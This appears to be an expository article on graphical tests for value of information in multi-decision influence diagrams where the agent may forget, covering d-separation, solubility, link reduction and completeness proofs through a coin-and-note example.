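# When an agent with limited memory gains from observing or influencing a variable: graphical tests for problems with several decisions

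## What the tests decide, and the ideas they rest on

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for chance events, an agent's choices and what the agent gains, and its arrows show which of these depend on which. Decision analysts use such diagrams to compute good choices, but sometimes the arrows alone, without any probabilities or payoffs, are enough to establish that the agent cannot gain by observing a given variable. The rules for establishing this are called graphical tests, and related tests concern whether the agent could gain by influencing a variable. The tests are settled for an agent that makes a single decision, but they are harder to get right, and in places still incomplete, for an agent that makes several decisions and may forget what it saw or did earlier.

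The tests can reduce computation, because a search for an optimal policy can skip policies that use a worthless observation. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) also describes uses in fairness and AI safety, such as checking whether a recruiter must consider an applicant's gender to perform optimally, or whether some optimal policy ignores a human overseer's correction.

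The note example is small but contains most of the difficulty. Someone tosses a fair coin, A. The agent sees it and makes a first decision, D1, which determines the content of a note, B. Later the agent reads the note and makes a second decision, D2, which is a guess at the coin. The utility U is 1 if D2 equals A and 0 otherwise. In the forgetting version the agent has only the note at D2, while in the remembering version it also remembers the coin. In each version, does the agent gain from seeing the coin at D1, and does it gain from reading the note at D2?

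### Diagrams, policies and memory

The arrows of the note example are A → D1, D1 → B, B → D2, D2 → U and A → U. The remembering version has one more, A → D2. An arrow into a chance variable such as B means that the probabilities of B may depend on the variable the arrow comes from. An arrow into a utility node means that the payoff may depend on that variable. An arrow into a decision, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides and may act on it. The arrows never form a directed cycle, and none leaves a utility node. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent cares about their sum.

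A *model* adds the numbers that a graph of this kind leaves open. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines a model as giving every variable a finite set of possible values, and every chance and utility variable its probabilities conditional on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The model gives decisions no probabilities, because the agent supplies those. A *decision rule* for D2 gives a probability for each option, for each thing the agent might see there. A *policy* consists of one decision rule for each decision.

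A policy turns the model into an ordinary probability distribution, from which the expected utility follows. For the forgetting version, with δ1 and δ2 for the two decision rules,

E[U] = Σ P(a) · δ1(d1 | a) · P(b | d1) · δ2(d2 | b) · U(a, d2),

where the sum runs over all values of a, d1, b and d2. In the remembering version δ2(d2 | b) becomes δ2(d2 | a, b) and nothing else changes. Forgetting therefore comes down to a restriction on the rules available at D2. The agent still picks its policy as a whole and in advance; what it lacks at D2 is the value of the coin, and it knows perfectly well how it meant to write its notes.

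Randomising does not help such an agent. The formula is linear in each decision rule separately, so one can hold δ1 fixed, replace δ2 with a deterministic rule that does at least as well, and then do the same for δ1. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) states the same result for decision trees, provided that the agent is not absentminded, meaning that it never passes through the same decision situation twice without being able to tell. This condition holds in an influence diagram because each decision occurs only once. A best policy can therefore be found among the finitely many deterministic ones. In the forgetting version, each decision has four deterministic rules, which makes 16 policies. If the agent can also see the coin at D2, that decision has 16 rules, which makes 64 policies.

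Older influence diagrams assumed that the agent recalls every earlier decision and everything it knew at the time, whether or not the diagram has an arrow for it. O'Reilly's *Influence Diagrams*, which dates the founding paper by Howard and Matheson to 1980, lists this assumption, "No Forgetting", among the three rules of the method. In 2001 Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, dropped it and introduced the limited-memory influence diagram, in which the parents of a decision are exactly the variables that the agent knows and takes into account there, so every memory needs its own arrow. (They write "policy" for a single decision rule and "strategy" for the full set, which can confuse a reader who moves between the papers.) A *memory link* is an information link to a later decision from an earlier one, or from something the agent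 saw at an earlier one. In the note example, A → D2 is the memory link, and strict no-forgetting would add D1 → D2 as well.

Lauritzen and Nilsson's running example is a pig breeder who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is diseased. The breeder makes three treatment decisions, a month apart, each time seeing the result of an imperfect test and choosing whether to give the pig a 100-kroner injection. A breeder who keeps full records has one piece of information at the first decision, three at the second and five at the third, so the diagram has nine information links. A breeder without records knows only the current test result, so the diagram has three. The best expected return is 729 kroner with records and 727 without, so the six extra links are together worth 2 kroner a pig. To earn the 727 kroner, the breeder leaves the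 pig untreated in the first month and afterwards treats it whenever the test is positive.

Dropping the no-forgetting assumption also lets the diagrams cover cases where nobody forgets anything. Lauritzen and Nilsson give the example of several people who share an aim but can communicate only in part. The forgetting version of the note example fits two such people as well as it fits one agent with a poor memory. Berker and colleagues distinguish information that a decision maker never observed, such as another player's cards in poker, from information that was observed and later forgotten. A limited-memory diagram represents both by omitting an arrow into a decision.

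### What an observation is worth

The idea of putting a number on an observation goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on information value theory. Write V(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy attains in the model M. The *value of information* of A for a decision D is

VoI(A → D) = V(M) − V(M without A → D),

where the second model lacks the one information link and is otherwise identical. If the difference is positive, the observation is *material* in that model. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use this comparison and extend it to variables that the agent does not yet see: add the link first, then compare. The extension only makes sense for variables that the decision cannot affect, since a link from a consequence of the decision back into the decision would close a loop.

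The simplest case is the coin without the note. There is one decision, D, and the arrows are A → D, A → U and D → U. A is a fair coin, and U is 1 if D matches it and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin names it and gets 1. An agent that doesn't see it and names heads with probability p is right with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5, whatever p is. The value of information is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the graph is the same, but an agent that doesn't see the coin can always name heads for an expected utility of 0.9, so the value of information is only 0.1.

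For a single agent, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it observes and follow any policy it could have followed without the link. In a two-player game, however, more memory can hurt, as Berker and colleagues note from earlier work.

Both maxima in the formula run over whole policies, so when the agent loses an observation at one decision, it may adjust its rules at all the others. In the forgetting version of the note example, the agent can write down the coin at D1 and copy the note at D2, for an expected utility of 1. Without A → D1 the note has no connection with the coin, and without B → D2 the agent has to guess without any information, so in either case the best it can do is 0.5. Each observation is therefore worth 0.5, and so are the two together, because losing both also leaves the agent with 0.5. In the remembering version, the agent can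 see the coin when it guesses, so it gets 1 with or without either link and each observation is worth nothing.

These differences are in units of utility. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that the value of information in money is only approximately such a difference. Berker and colleagues instead take the ratio of the two maxima and look for the non-negative payoffs that make it largest. In coin-matching the ratio is 2.

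### Reading independence from the arrows

Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two does not change the probabilities of the other. Observations become useless because of this kind of independence, and *d-separation* is the standard method for finding it in a graph. In *Causal Networks*, first published in 1988, Verma and Pearl (2013) define d-separation and prove that every independence it finds holds.

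The method works on paths, which may follow arrows forwards or backwards. At each variable between the ends of a path, the two neighbouring arrows on the path form a chain, a fork or a collider.

In a chain, the arrows all point the same way, as in A → B → C. Suppose A is the result of a coin flip, B is a note recording it, and C is a smudged photocopy of the note. The photocopy is evidence about the coin, but it adds nothing for someone who has already read the note. Knowing the middle variable therefore blocks the path between A and C.

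In a fork, B ← A → C, both arrows leave the middle variable. For example, two witnesses look at the same coin (A) and each writes a report (B and C), with occasional mistakes. The reports tend to agree, so one is evidence about the other. But anyone who already knows which side the coin shows learns nothing more about one report from the other, so knowing the middle variable again blocks the path.

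A collider behaves the opposite way. Suppose A and C are fair coins tossed independently, and B records whether they match, so that A → B ← C. Someone who learns that they match can then infer C from A. Verma and Pearl describe the general pattern as two unrelated causes of a symptom, which may become related once the symptom is observed. Observing a descendant of the collider, a variable further along the arrows from it, has the same effect in a weaker form. If a source that is right 90% of the time reports that the coins match, seeing A raises the probability of guessing C correctly from 0.5 to 0.9.

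A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set. A path that is not blocked is *active*. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Otherwise, they are d-connected given that set.

D-separation also identifies every independence that the graph implies. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) shows that for every directed acyclic graph, some probability distribution has exactly those independencies. So if two variables are d-connected, they are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph.

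### The test for a single decision

Suppose D is the agent's only decision and A is one of the things it observes there. Then A can be valuable if and only if two conditions hold:

- the graph has a directed path from D to U;
- A is d-connected to U given D and the agent's other observations at D.

When there are several utility nodes, the second condition applies only to those that D can affect. Carey and colleagues state the test in essentially this form, as do Everitt and colleagues.

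The coin-matching graph passes the test because D → U is the required directed path, and A → U is a path from A to U with no intermediate variable that could block it. Without A → U, the only path from A to U is A → D → U, which is blocked because D is among the known variables. The observation is then worthless, and the agent may as well choose between its two actions directly instead of among the four deterministic rules that map the coin to an action. Without D → U, the observation is worthless because the agent's action has no effect on U.

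The agent's other observations can remove or create the value of observing a variable. Suppose the coin-matching agent sees both the coin A and a clerk's copy B of it. Four paths lead from B to U. The known coin blocks the three that run through it, B ← A → U, B ← A → D → U and B → D ← A → U, and the known decision blocks the fourth, B → D → U, so the copy is worthless. In a second task, the agent must name another coin C that it cannot see, and it observes both A and a signal B that tells whether the two coins match. A alone is irrelevant to C, but B is a collider on the path A → B ← C → U, and the path is active because the agent knows B. The observation of A therefore passes the test, and it is in fact valuable, since the agent can work out C from A and B and get 1, while with B alone it gets 0.5.

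Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their graph, high school affects the quality of a student's education, which affects the grade, while gender affects only the prediction. High school passes the test. Gender fails because it is connected to the prediction's accuracy only through the prediction itself, which is the decision, so an optimal predictor doesn't need it. They also use the example to show how easy it is to choose the wrong conditioning set. Taken literally, a criterion that Nielsen and Jensen proposed in 1999 conditions on all the observations, including the one being tested, and by that rule high school would be worthless too.

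Observing A is worthless if either condition fails. If no directed path runs from D to U, every rule at D gives the same expected utility. If A is d-separated from U given D and the other observations, c, then E[U | d, c, a] = E[U | d, c] for every action d. The action that maximises the right-hand side does not depend on a, so the agent can choose it without observing A.

The converse, that any observation passing the test can be valuable, is harder to prove. D-connection guarantees that U can depend on A, but A is worth observing only if it can affect which decision is best. Let A be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, let D be 0 or 1, and let U = A + D. Seeing the coin helps the agent predict its utility, but D = 1 is best either way, so the observation is worth 0. Everitt and colleagues stress that the completeness of d-separation is therefore not enough to prove the converse. For every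 graph that meets the two conditions, they construct a model in which the observation is material.

### What a verdict on a graph means

"Worthless" means that the best expected utility is the same with the observation as without it in every model of the graph, whatever the probabilities, the payoffs and the number of possible values per variable. "Can be valuable" means that the observation has value in at least one model, which may not be the model that someone actually faces. For example, matching the coin and adding to it, as in U = A + D, are two models of the same graph, but the observation is worth 0.5 in the first and nothing in the second. Everitt and colleagues also note that graphical results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

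A test is *sound* if every variable it marks as worthless is worthless in every model of the graph. It is *complete* if every variable it does not mark is valuable in at least one model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a test that marks nothing is sound and a test that marks everything is complete. Carey and colleagues give a more realistic example, a test that checks only for a directed path from D to U. This test is sound, but in the graph A → D → U it fails to mark A, even though no model makes A valuable. The two-condition test is both sound and complete for a single decision, so no test that uses only the graph can do better.

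The test remains sound with several decisions. Carey and colleagues point out that both arguments for worthlessness still hold: an agent can ignore what it sees at a decision that does not lead to utility, and it can ignore an observation that gives no information about utility beyond what the decision and the other observations give. The difficulty is with completeness. In the forgetting version of the note example, B is d-connected to U given D2, along B ← D1 ← A → U, but whether the note is useful depends on the rule at D1. Suppose the agent always writes heads and always guesses heads, for an expected utility of 0.5. Changing only what it writes doesn't help, because the guess ignores the note. Changing only how it guesses doesn't help either, because the note is always the same. The agent has to change both rules at once to reach 1. Lauritzen and Nilsson call such a policy a local maximum.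 In the remembering version, the agent's best rule at D2 is to guess the coin it sees, however it wrote the note. A diagram is *soluble* if its decisions can be ordered so that each has an optimal rule that is independent in this way, and for soluble diagrams the test extends to several decisions without much change.

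## Finding worthless observations when nothing important is forgotten

The arrows of a diagram determine whether it is soluble. If it is, one can find the worthless observations by applying the single-decision test to the information links, deleting a link that fails, and testing the others again. These deletions are safe in any diagram, but van Merwijk and colleagues proved that in a soluble diagram, each remaining link from a chance variable is also valuable in at least one model.

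### Testing for solubility

The solubility test gives each decision an extra parent, called a *policy node*, whose value is the decision rule the agent follows there. In the note example, the policy node of D1, written Π1, could take values such as "copy the coin", "write the opposite" and "always write heads". Policy nodes exist only for the test, and the agent never observes them.

Let U(D) be the set of utility nodes downstream of a decision D, meaning those that a directed path from D reaches. In the definition that van Merwijk and colleagues use, a diagram is soluble if its decisions have an ordering in which every decision D meets the condition

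policy nodes of earlier decisions ⊥ U(D) | D and everything the agent sees at D,

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. If the condition holds, then knowing the earlier rules would not help the agent predict the utilities that D can affect, so it can choose its rule at D before settling the earlier ones. The condition doesn't mention later decisions because the agent works backwards. By the time it comes to D, it has already fixed its rules for everything after D.

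For the remembering version of the note example, we order D1 before D2. D1 needs no check because it has no earlier decisions. At D2 the agent sees the coin A and the note B. Of the four paths from Π1 to U, two start with Π1 → D1 → B and two with Π1 → D1 ← A. Knowing the note blocks the first two, since B is the middle of a chain on both, and knowing the coin blocks the other two, since A is the middle of a fork. The condition therefore holds, and the diagram is soluble.

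In the forgetting version, the agent sees only the note B at D2. The path Π1 → D1 ← A → U is active because the agent does not know A but does know B, a descendant of the collider D1. The opposite ordering also fails, because it would require D1 and A to separate Π2 from U, and the path Π2 → D2 → U avoids both. These are the only two orderings, so the diagram is insoluble.

The active path corresponds to a practical problem for the agent, which cannot interpret the note or decide what to guess until it has chosen a rule for writing it. If the note reads "heads", the probability that the coin shows heads is 1 under the copying rule, 0 under the reversing rule and 0.5 under the rule of always writing heads.

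### Forgetting that does no harm

Strict no-forgetting guarantees solubility. A path from an earlier policy node first reaches that policy's decision. If the path continues onwards from the decision, the remembered decision blocks it. If it goes back to something the agent observed when making the decision, that remembered observation blocks it.

But a diagram can be soluble even if the agent forgets some things. The remembering version of the note example has no arrow D1 → D2, so the agent forgets what it chose to write, but this makes no difference. Lauritzen and Nilsson give a larger case by altering their pig example. From the second visit on, the breeder also learns the previous month's test result and treatment and, unrealistically, whether the pig was really healthy, but nothing older. At the third visit, the breeder no longer knows about the first month, but the diagram is still soluble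 because the second month's health and treatment make the first month irrelevant to anything that follows. The original version, without records, is insoluble because how far the breeder should trust a positive test depends on how common the disease is by then, which depends on the earlier treatment rules.

Lauritzen and Nilsson use the altered diagram to limit how far a strategy in the original problem can fall short of the best. The better-informed breeder earns at most 732 kroner a pig and could follow any strategy open to the breeder without records, so the breeder without records can't earn more than 732 kroner either. The strategy that earns 727 kroner without records is therefore at most 5 kroner short of the best. In a four-month problem, enumeration can confirm that this strategy is the best, but such a bound can also be found when enumeration is too slow.

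Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, distinguish perfect recall from *sufficient recall*, where the agent has enough access to the past to choose optimally. They give an example from economics, in which a consumer lives for two periods and enjoys second-period consumption less if they consumed a lot in the first. In the second period, the consumer needs to know their wealth, income and earlier consumption, but can forget their initial income and bank balance. If earlier consumption didn't affect later enjoyment, they could forget that too.

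Solubility also makes an optimal policy easier to find. Benthall and Lujan note that searching two stages at once means considering every combination of policies, whereas if the later stage is solved first, the numbers of options are mostly added rather than multiplied. In the remembering version, the agent therefore doesn't need to evaluate all 64 deterministic policies. It compares two guesses for each of the four combinations of coin and note, then four rules for writing, for a total of 12 evaluations.

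The backward method can accept a bad rule at the last decision if the other decisions follow deterministic rules. Suppose the agent always writes "heads", and the rule at D2 is to name the side the coin shows if the note says heads and the opposite side if it says tails. This rule earns 1, because the note never says tails, but it would earn only 0.5 if the agent used the copying rule to write the note. Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this problem by having the other decisions choose uniformly at random while they find the best rule for the last one, so that every possible observation has some weight. They note that two results in a 1994 paper by Zhang and colleagues are inaccurate because deterministic rules elsewhere can hide such a mistake.

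One can find a suitable ordering without trying them all, which would take too long with many decisions. One starts with a decision that could come last, meaning that its downstream utilities are d-separated from the policy nodes of all the other decisions. One puts it last, treats it as a chance variable from then on, and repeats this with the remaining decisions. When several decisions qualify, picking one over another cannot make the search fail, since settling one decision only reduces the number of policy nodes that the others' downstream utilities must be d-separated from.

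Lauritzen and Nilsson search in this way, but their condition is stricter than the one with policy nodes. They require the downstream utilities to be d-separated from the other decisions and from everything the agent sees at those decisions. For example, two shopkeepers who pool their profits each see a different demand signal and set one price. Each shop's profit depends on its own price and on both signals. Neither shopkeeper's best pricing rule depends on the other's, and the diagram passes the policy-node test. It fails the stricter test because each shop's profit depends on a signal that only the other shopkeeper sees.

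### Removing links one at a time

An information link A → D is *non-requisite* if

A ⊥ U(D) | D and the agent's other observations at D,

and *requisite* otherwise. If no utility node lies downstream of D, then U(D) is empty and every link into D is non-requisite. This one condition therefore covers both parts of the single-decision test. The procedure is to delete one non-requisite link, test the remaining links in the new graph, and continue until all of them are requisite. The result is the *reduced diagram*.

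In the remembering version the procedure takes three rounds:

| Link | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B → D2 | non-requisite: A and D2 separate B from U | deleted | deleted |
| A → D1 | requisite: A → U is active and D1 can affect U | non-requisite: D1 no longer leads to U | deleted |
| A → D2 | requisite: A → U is active | requisite | requisite |

The agent learns nothing about the coin from the note that it doesn't already remember, so B → D2 is deleted first. This removes the only directed path from D1 to U, D1 → B → D2 → U. After that, what the agent writes has no effect on its utility, so it gains nothing from seeing the coin when it writes, and A → D1 is deleted too. The only observation left is A → D2, and the agent only has to match the coin at D2.

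Testing each link once in the original diagram would have failed to identify A → D1 as worthless, because that link is requisite as long as somebody reads the note. This mistake is easy to make, especially when starting with the earliest decision.

The order of the deletions doesn't affect the result. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that a non-requisite link stays non-requisite after other non-requisite links are deleted, so every diagram has exactly one reduced diagram.

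Suppose the agent sees two perfect copies of the coin. Either copy is worthless given the other, but the agent needs one of them. The procedure keeps both links because it uses only the graph, and the arrows from the coin to its copies do not show that the copies are perfect. Each copy remains d-connected to U through the coin, so both links are requisite. The test therefore keeps one more link than the agent needs in this particular model.

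In a soluble diagram, it is enough to visit each decision once, starting with the last in the ordering and working backwards. Each visit deletes the non-requisite links into the decision and then treats the decision as a chance variable. Lauritzen and Nilsson show that a requisite link into a decision that qualifies for the last place stays requisite whatever happens elsewhere, so the decision doesn't need another visit. If no decision qualifies, their algorithm goes through all the remaining decisions, deletes the non-requisite links it finds, and checks again for a decision that qualifies.

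A diagram that fails the solubility test should be reduced and tested again before anyone treats it as insoluble, because deleting links can make an insoluble diagram soluble. Reducing a soluble diagram never makes it insoluble. Lauritzen and Nilsson give an example by taking the altered pig problem and sending the first month's test result to the third decision instead of the second. The old result doesn't help with the third decision, but the diagram is insoluble while that link remains. At the second visit the breeder knows the first treatment but not the test result behind it, and a later decision might depend on that result, so the rule for choosing the first treatment seems to matter when choosing the second. Removing the link makes the diagram soluble.

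### Why the deletions are safe

Let A → D be a non-requisite link. Fix any rules whatever at the other decisions, and write c for the agent's other observations at D. Then two facts hold for every option d:

- for a utility node U₁ downstream of D, E[U₁ | d, c, a] = E[U₁ | d, c], because the link is non-requisite;
- for a utility node U₂ that is not downstream of D, E[U₂ | d, c, a] = E[U₂ | c, a], because D cannot affect it.

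The agent wants the option d that maximises the total. Terms of the first kind contain d but not a, and terms of the second kind contain a but not d. The same option is therefore best for every value of a. So whatever rules the agent follows elsewhere, it has a best reply at D that ignores A. (For these expectations to exist, every option at D needs a positive probability, and Lauritzen and Nilsson provide one by letting D choose uniformly at random during the calculation.)

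This means that an agent with an optimal policy can replace its rule at D with the best reply that ignores A, keep all its other rules, and lose nothing. The new policy doesn't use the link, so the best expected utility is the same without it. The same argument applies to each later deletion, starting from the smaller diagram, so the best expected utility never changes and all the deleted links *together* are worth nothing. This is a stronger claim than that each link is worth nothing by itself, as the two perfect copies of the coin show.

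The argument holds for arbitrary rules at the other decisions, even if the best rule at D depends on them. It therefore does not require solubility, and a deleted link is worthless in an insoluble diagram too. However, the procedure may delete very little in such a diagram. In the forgetting version of the note example, both links are requisite from the start, so the procedure deletes nothing.

The argument also covers links from the agent's own earlier decisions. If we add D1 → D2 to the remembering version, the coin, the note and the guess separate D1 from U, so the link can be removed. But even if such a link remains, the graph may still show for other reasons that it has no value, which is why the completeness theorem applies only to chance variables.

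### Links that are not in the diagram

Van Merwijk and colleagues explain that the same test can be used to check whether the agent would gain from an observation it does not yet have. One adds the missing link to the diagram and then runs the test. The diagram must be soluble with the link in it and, as before, the link must not create a loop.

Adding the link A → D2 to the forgetting version lets the agent see the coin again at D2. This produces the remembering version, which is soluble, and the new link survives the reduction, so seeing the coin again can be valuable. In the model described so far it is worth nothing, because an agent that reads its own accurate note already gets 1. But if the note is random half the time and the agent can't tell when, the agent guesses right with probability 0.75 from the note and 1 from the coin, so seeing the coin again is worth 0.25.

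The diagram has to be soluble with the added link included. For example, deleting B → D2 from the forgetting version leaves the agent guessing without reading anything. This diagram is soluble, because the collider at D1 has no known descendant and therefore blocks the path from Π1 to U. Restoring the link to test whether the note is useful makes the diagram insoluble again. The reduction could still have shown the note to be worthless by deleting the link, but the fact that the link survives does not yet prove that the note can be valuable.

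A tester can also choose the wrong conditioning set, either by including the observation under test or by leaving out the decision. Leaving out the decision makes nearly every observation appear useful, because the path from the observation through the decision to the utility is then open.

Leaving memory links out of a diagram can change whether the test finds an observation worthless. Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, first published in 1999, assume no-forgetting and draw an arrow from a chance variable only to the first decision at which the agent knows it. Under this convention, a note example in which the agent remembers everything has exactly the same arrows as the forgetting version here. The diagram is soluble and the note is worthless under their convention, but if the same diagram is read as a limited-memory one, it is insoluble and the note is worth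 0.5. Anyone who takes a diagram from this literature should draw in all the memory links before running the test, and let the reduction remove the ones that don't matter.

### Earlier criteria

Before Lauritzen and Nilsson, several researchers had looked for worthless observations in problems with many decisions, all assuming that the agent forgets nothing. According to Lauritzen and Nilsson, the criterion in Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon's 1998 note on redundancy in influence diagrams matches theirs when a no-forgetting diagram has a single utility node.

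In the same year, Shachter (2013) proposed a faster method in *Bayes-Ball*. It finds active paths by sending an imaginary ball through the graph. The ball starts at the variables of interest and passes through, bounces back or stops at each node, depending on whether the node is known and which direction the ball came from. Only the observed variables that the ball reaches may carry information. For decision problems, the method starts with the last decision and sends the ball from the utilities downstream of it. At each earlier decision, it continues from any further utilities that this decision affects and from the observations it found necessary for the next decision. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, whereas the fastest earlier algorithm needed that much time for each decision.

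Because it includes those later observations, the method keeps too much. In one of Shachter's examples, a decision maker designs an experiment at some cost, then chooses an action whose benefit depends on the state of the world. The decision maker has past data about that state from the start. Suppose the decision maker will also see the state itself before acting. The algorithm still lists the past data as requisite for the design decision, because they help predict the state and therefore the benefit. Shachter acknowledges that if cost and benefit are added together, the best design does not depend on the data, which are needed only to calculate how much the policy is worth. The reduction correctly removes the past data from the design decision. It first deletes every link into the action except the one from the state, so that the design affects only its own cost. It then deletes the link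 from the past data to the design.

Nielsen and Jensen made the same objection to Shachter's algorithm, with their own example, and tried to give an exact criterion. They call a variable *required* for a decision if the optimal strategy for that decision depends on the variable in some model. Their rules first identify the utilities relevant to a decision, including those it affects only through what the agent will know at later decisions. They then identify the observations that bear on those utilities, either directly or through a later decision. The two groups of rules refer to each other, but every reference is to a later decision, so the process ends.

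For no-forgetting diagrams, these approaches identify the same worthless observations. Lauritzen and Nilsson state that their reduction deletes exactly the links from variables that are not required in Nielsen and Jensen's sense, and that these are also the variables that are not requisite by the definition in Shachter's 1999 paper, *Efficient Value of Information Computation*. The advantages of their procedure are that it needs only one condition, applied repeatedly, and that it also works for agents that forget.

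Nielsen and Jensen also claimed that their rules were complete. Van Merwijk and colleagues, following Everitt and colleagues, find two faults in the claim. One is in the conditioning set, which, as the rule is written, includes the observation being tested and leaves out the decision. The omission looks like a slip of wording, since the probability formula that Nielsen and Jensen give to explain the rule includes the decision.

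The second, more serious fault is that Nielsen and Jensen work through several examples with specific payoffs and say the general result is apparent from them, instead of constructing a suitable model for every graph. Their general argument only establishes that an observation d-connected to a relevant utility can change the expected utility. An observation can do that without changing the best choice, as the case U = A + D shows. This flaw in the proof doesn't show that the rules give wrong answers in no-forgetting diagrams once the conditioning set is right, but completeness had no adequate proof for problems with several decisions until 2022.

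In *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, Shachter (2016) later distinguished three ideas that are easy to confuse here: whether a choice affects another variable (*responsiveness*), whether seeing a variable before the decision changes the choice and so improves it (*materiality*), and whether variables are statistically dependent once the agent decides optimally. In the experiment example, the past data are informative about the benefit but not material to the design.

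### Software

Van Merwijk and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had implemented the reduction test for several decisions in pycid, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams. Previously, the library's test for value of information worked only on diagrams with one decision. In May 2026 Benthall and Lujan still referred to pycid as the software implementation of this line of research, and described their own library, scikit-agent, for the models in their paper.

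The two versions of the note example are a convenient test for any implementation, including later releases of pycid. A correct implementation should report the remembering version as soluble and remove two of its three information links, leaving only A → D2. It should report the forgetting version as insoluble and, if it reduces the diagram anyway, keep both information links.

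## Showing that a remaining observation can be valuable

Every link that the reduction deletes is worthless. Showing that the links it keeps can be valuable requires a separate proof, which Van Merwijk and colleagues gave for soluble diagrams. Let A → D be an information link from a chance variable A to a decision D in a soluble diagram. Then A has positive value for D in some model of the diagram if and only if the reduced diagram still contains A → D.

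The "only if" half follows because the deletions are safe. The "if" half is harder because it requires a suitable model for every remaining link in every soluble diagram. The proof shows how to construct these models.

The theorem leaves out links from earlier decisions because such a link can remain without being valuable. In a diagram with the arrows D1 → D2, D1 → U and D2 → U, the link D1 → D2 remains because D1 → U is an active path. But the agent sees nothing at D1, so it can fix its choice there in advance and plan its choice at D2 accordingly. It then loses nothing if it can't observe D1 when it chooses D2, so the link has no value in any model.

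### One decision

With a single decision D, the recipe is the one Everitt and colleagues used. It starts from two paths that must exist if A → D survives. The *information path* runs from A to a utility node U that D can affect, and it is active given D and the agent's other observations. The *control path* is a directed path from D to U. If the information path contains a collider, it can be active only because the agent observes the collider or a variable downstream of it, so the recipe adds a shortest directed path from each collider to D, called an *observation path*. Van Merwijk and colleagues call these paths together a *system*.

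The next step is to choose probabilities and payoffs. Chance variables outside the system get a constant value, so they can't help the agent. For example, when the agent sees both a coin and a clerk's copy of it, the model for the coin's link leaves the clerk's copy blank.

If the information path has no colliders, the model is coin-matching with longer paths. The variable at the source of the information path is a fair random bit, and the other variables on that path copy it to A and to U. The variables on the control path copy the agent's choice to U, which is 1 if the choice equals the bit and 0 otherwise. As in plain coin-matching, the observation is worth 0.5.

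With colliders, copying isn't possible, because a collider has two parents on the path and has to combine them. The recipe uses *exclusive-or*, written ⊕, which is 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The earlier task of naming a hidden coin, given another coin and a signal whether the two match, is the case with one collider. With two colliders, the information path is

A → B1 ← F → B2 ← C → U.

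A, F and C are independent fair bits, B1 = A ⊕ F, and B2 = F ⊕ C. The agent sees A, B1 and B2, and gets 1 if it names C. It can do so by computing

A ⊕ B1 ⊕ B2 = A ⊕ (A ⊕ F) ⊕ (F ⊕ C) = C,

since any bit that appears twice cancels. Without A, it can't do better than chance. If one turned over all three of the bits A, F and C, both signals would stay the same, so whatever the signals are, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same coding works for any number of colliders, and the observation is always worth 0.5.

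D-connection alone guarantees only that A can provide information about U. Here the agent must reproduce that information, so its best choice depends on it.

### Two decisions

A small extension of the note example shows what goes wrong with several decisions. We start from the remembering version, in which the agent sees both the coin and the note at D2, and add a hidden variable C and a clue R. The clue depends on the note and on C (B → R, C → R), the agent sees the clue at D2 (R → D2), and the payoff may depend on C (C → U).

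The extended diagram is soluble, because the coin and the note still block every path from the policy node of D1 to U. But the note is no longer redundant, because the agent knows R, which makes the path B → R ← C → U active. The reduction therefore keeps B → D2, so D1 still leads to U and A → D1 remains too. By the theorem, seeing the coin at D1 must be valuable in some model of this diagram.

The single-decision recipe doesn't produce such a model. For the link A → D1, the information path is A → U and the control path is D1 → B → D2 → U. In the resulting model, the coin A is a fair bit, the note B copies the agent's choice at D1, and U is 1 if the choice at D2 equals the coin. The agent is meant to write down the coin at D1 and copy the note at D2, but it also sees the coin at D2, so it can ignore the note and name the coin. It then gets 1 whatever it wrote at D1, so seeing the coin at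 D1 has no value in this model.

The control path causes a problem because it passes through a second decision, where the agent need not copy. Carey and colleagues state more generally that if a decision's control path contains later decisions, the model must give the agent a reason to pass the information along at each of them.

The repair uses C and R. Let C be a string of two independent fair bits, in positions 0 and 1. The note B is a position, which the agent picks at D1, and R is the bit of C at that position. At D2 the agent reports a pair (i, j), meaning "the bit at position i is j". The payoff has two parts:

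U = [i = A] + [the bit of C at position i is j],

where a square bracket is worth 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The agent earns one point if the reported position equals the coin, and another if it is right about the bit.

If the agent sees the coin at D1, it can pick the position that equals the coin. At D2 it then reports that position and the revealed bit, and it gets 2. This is the only way to be sure of 2. To be sure of the bit, the agent must report the position it picked at D1, because it has no information about the other bit. To be sure of the point for the position, it must report the position that equals the coin. So the position it picked at D1 must equal the coin.

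Now remove A → D1. The agent has to pick a position without seeing the coin, so whatever its rule, the position equals the coin with probability 0.5. At D2 it sees the coin, the position and the revealed bit, and has these options:

| Situation at D2 | Report | Expected points for the position | Expected points for the bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picked position equals the coin | picked position, revealed bit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
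| picked position differs from the coin | picked position, revealed bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| picked position differs from the coin | other position, guessed bit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When the picked position differs from the coin, the agent does best to report the other position and guess the bit. Its best expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so seeing the coin at D1 is worth 2 − 1.75 = 0.25. Van Merwijk and colleagues state only that the best score without the observation is below 2, which is enough for the proof.

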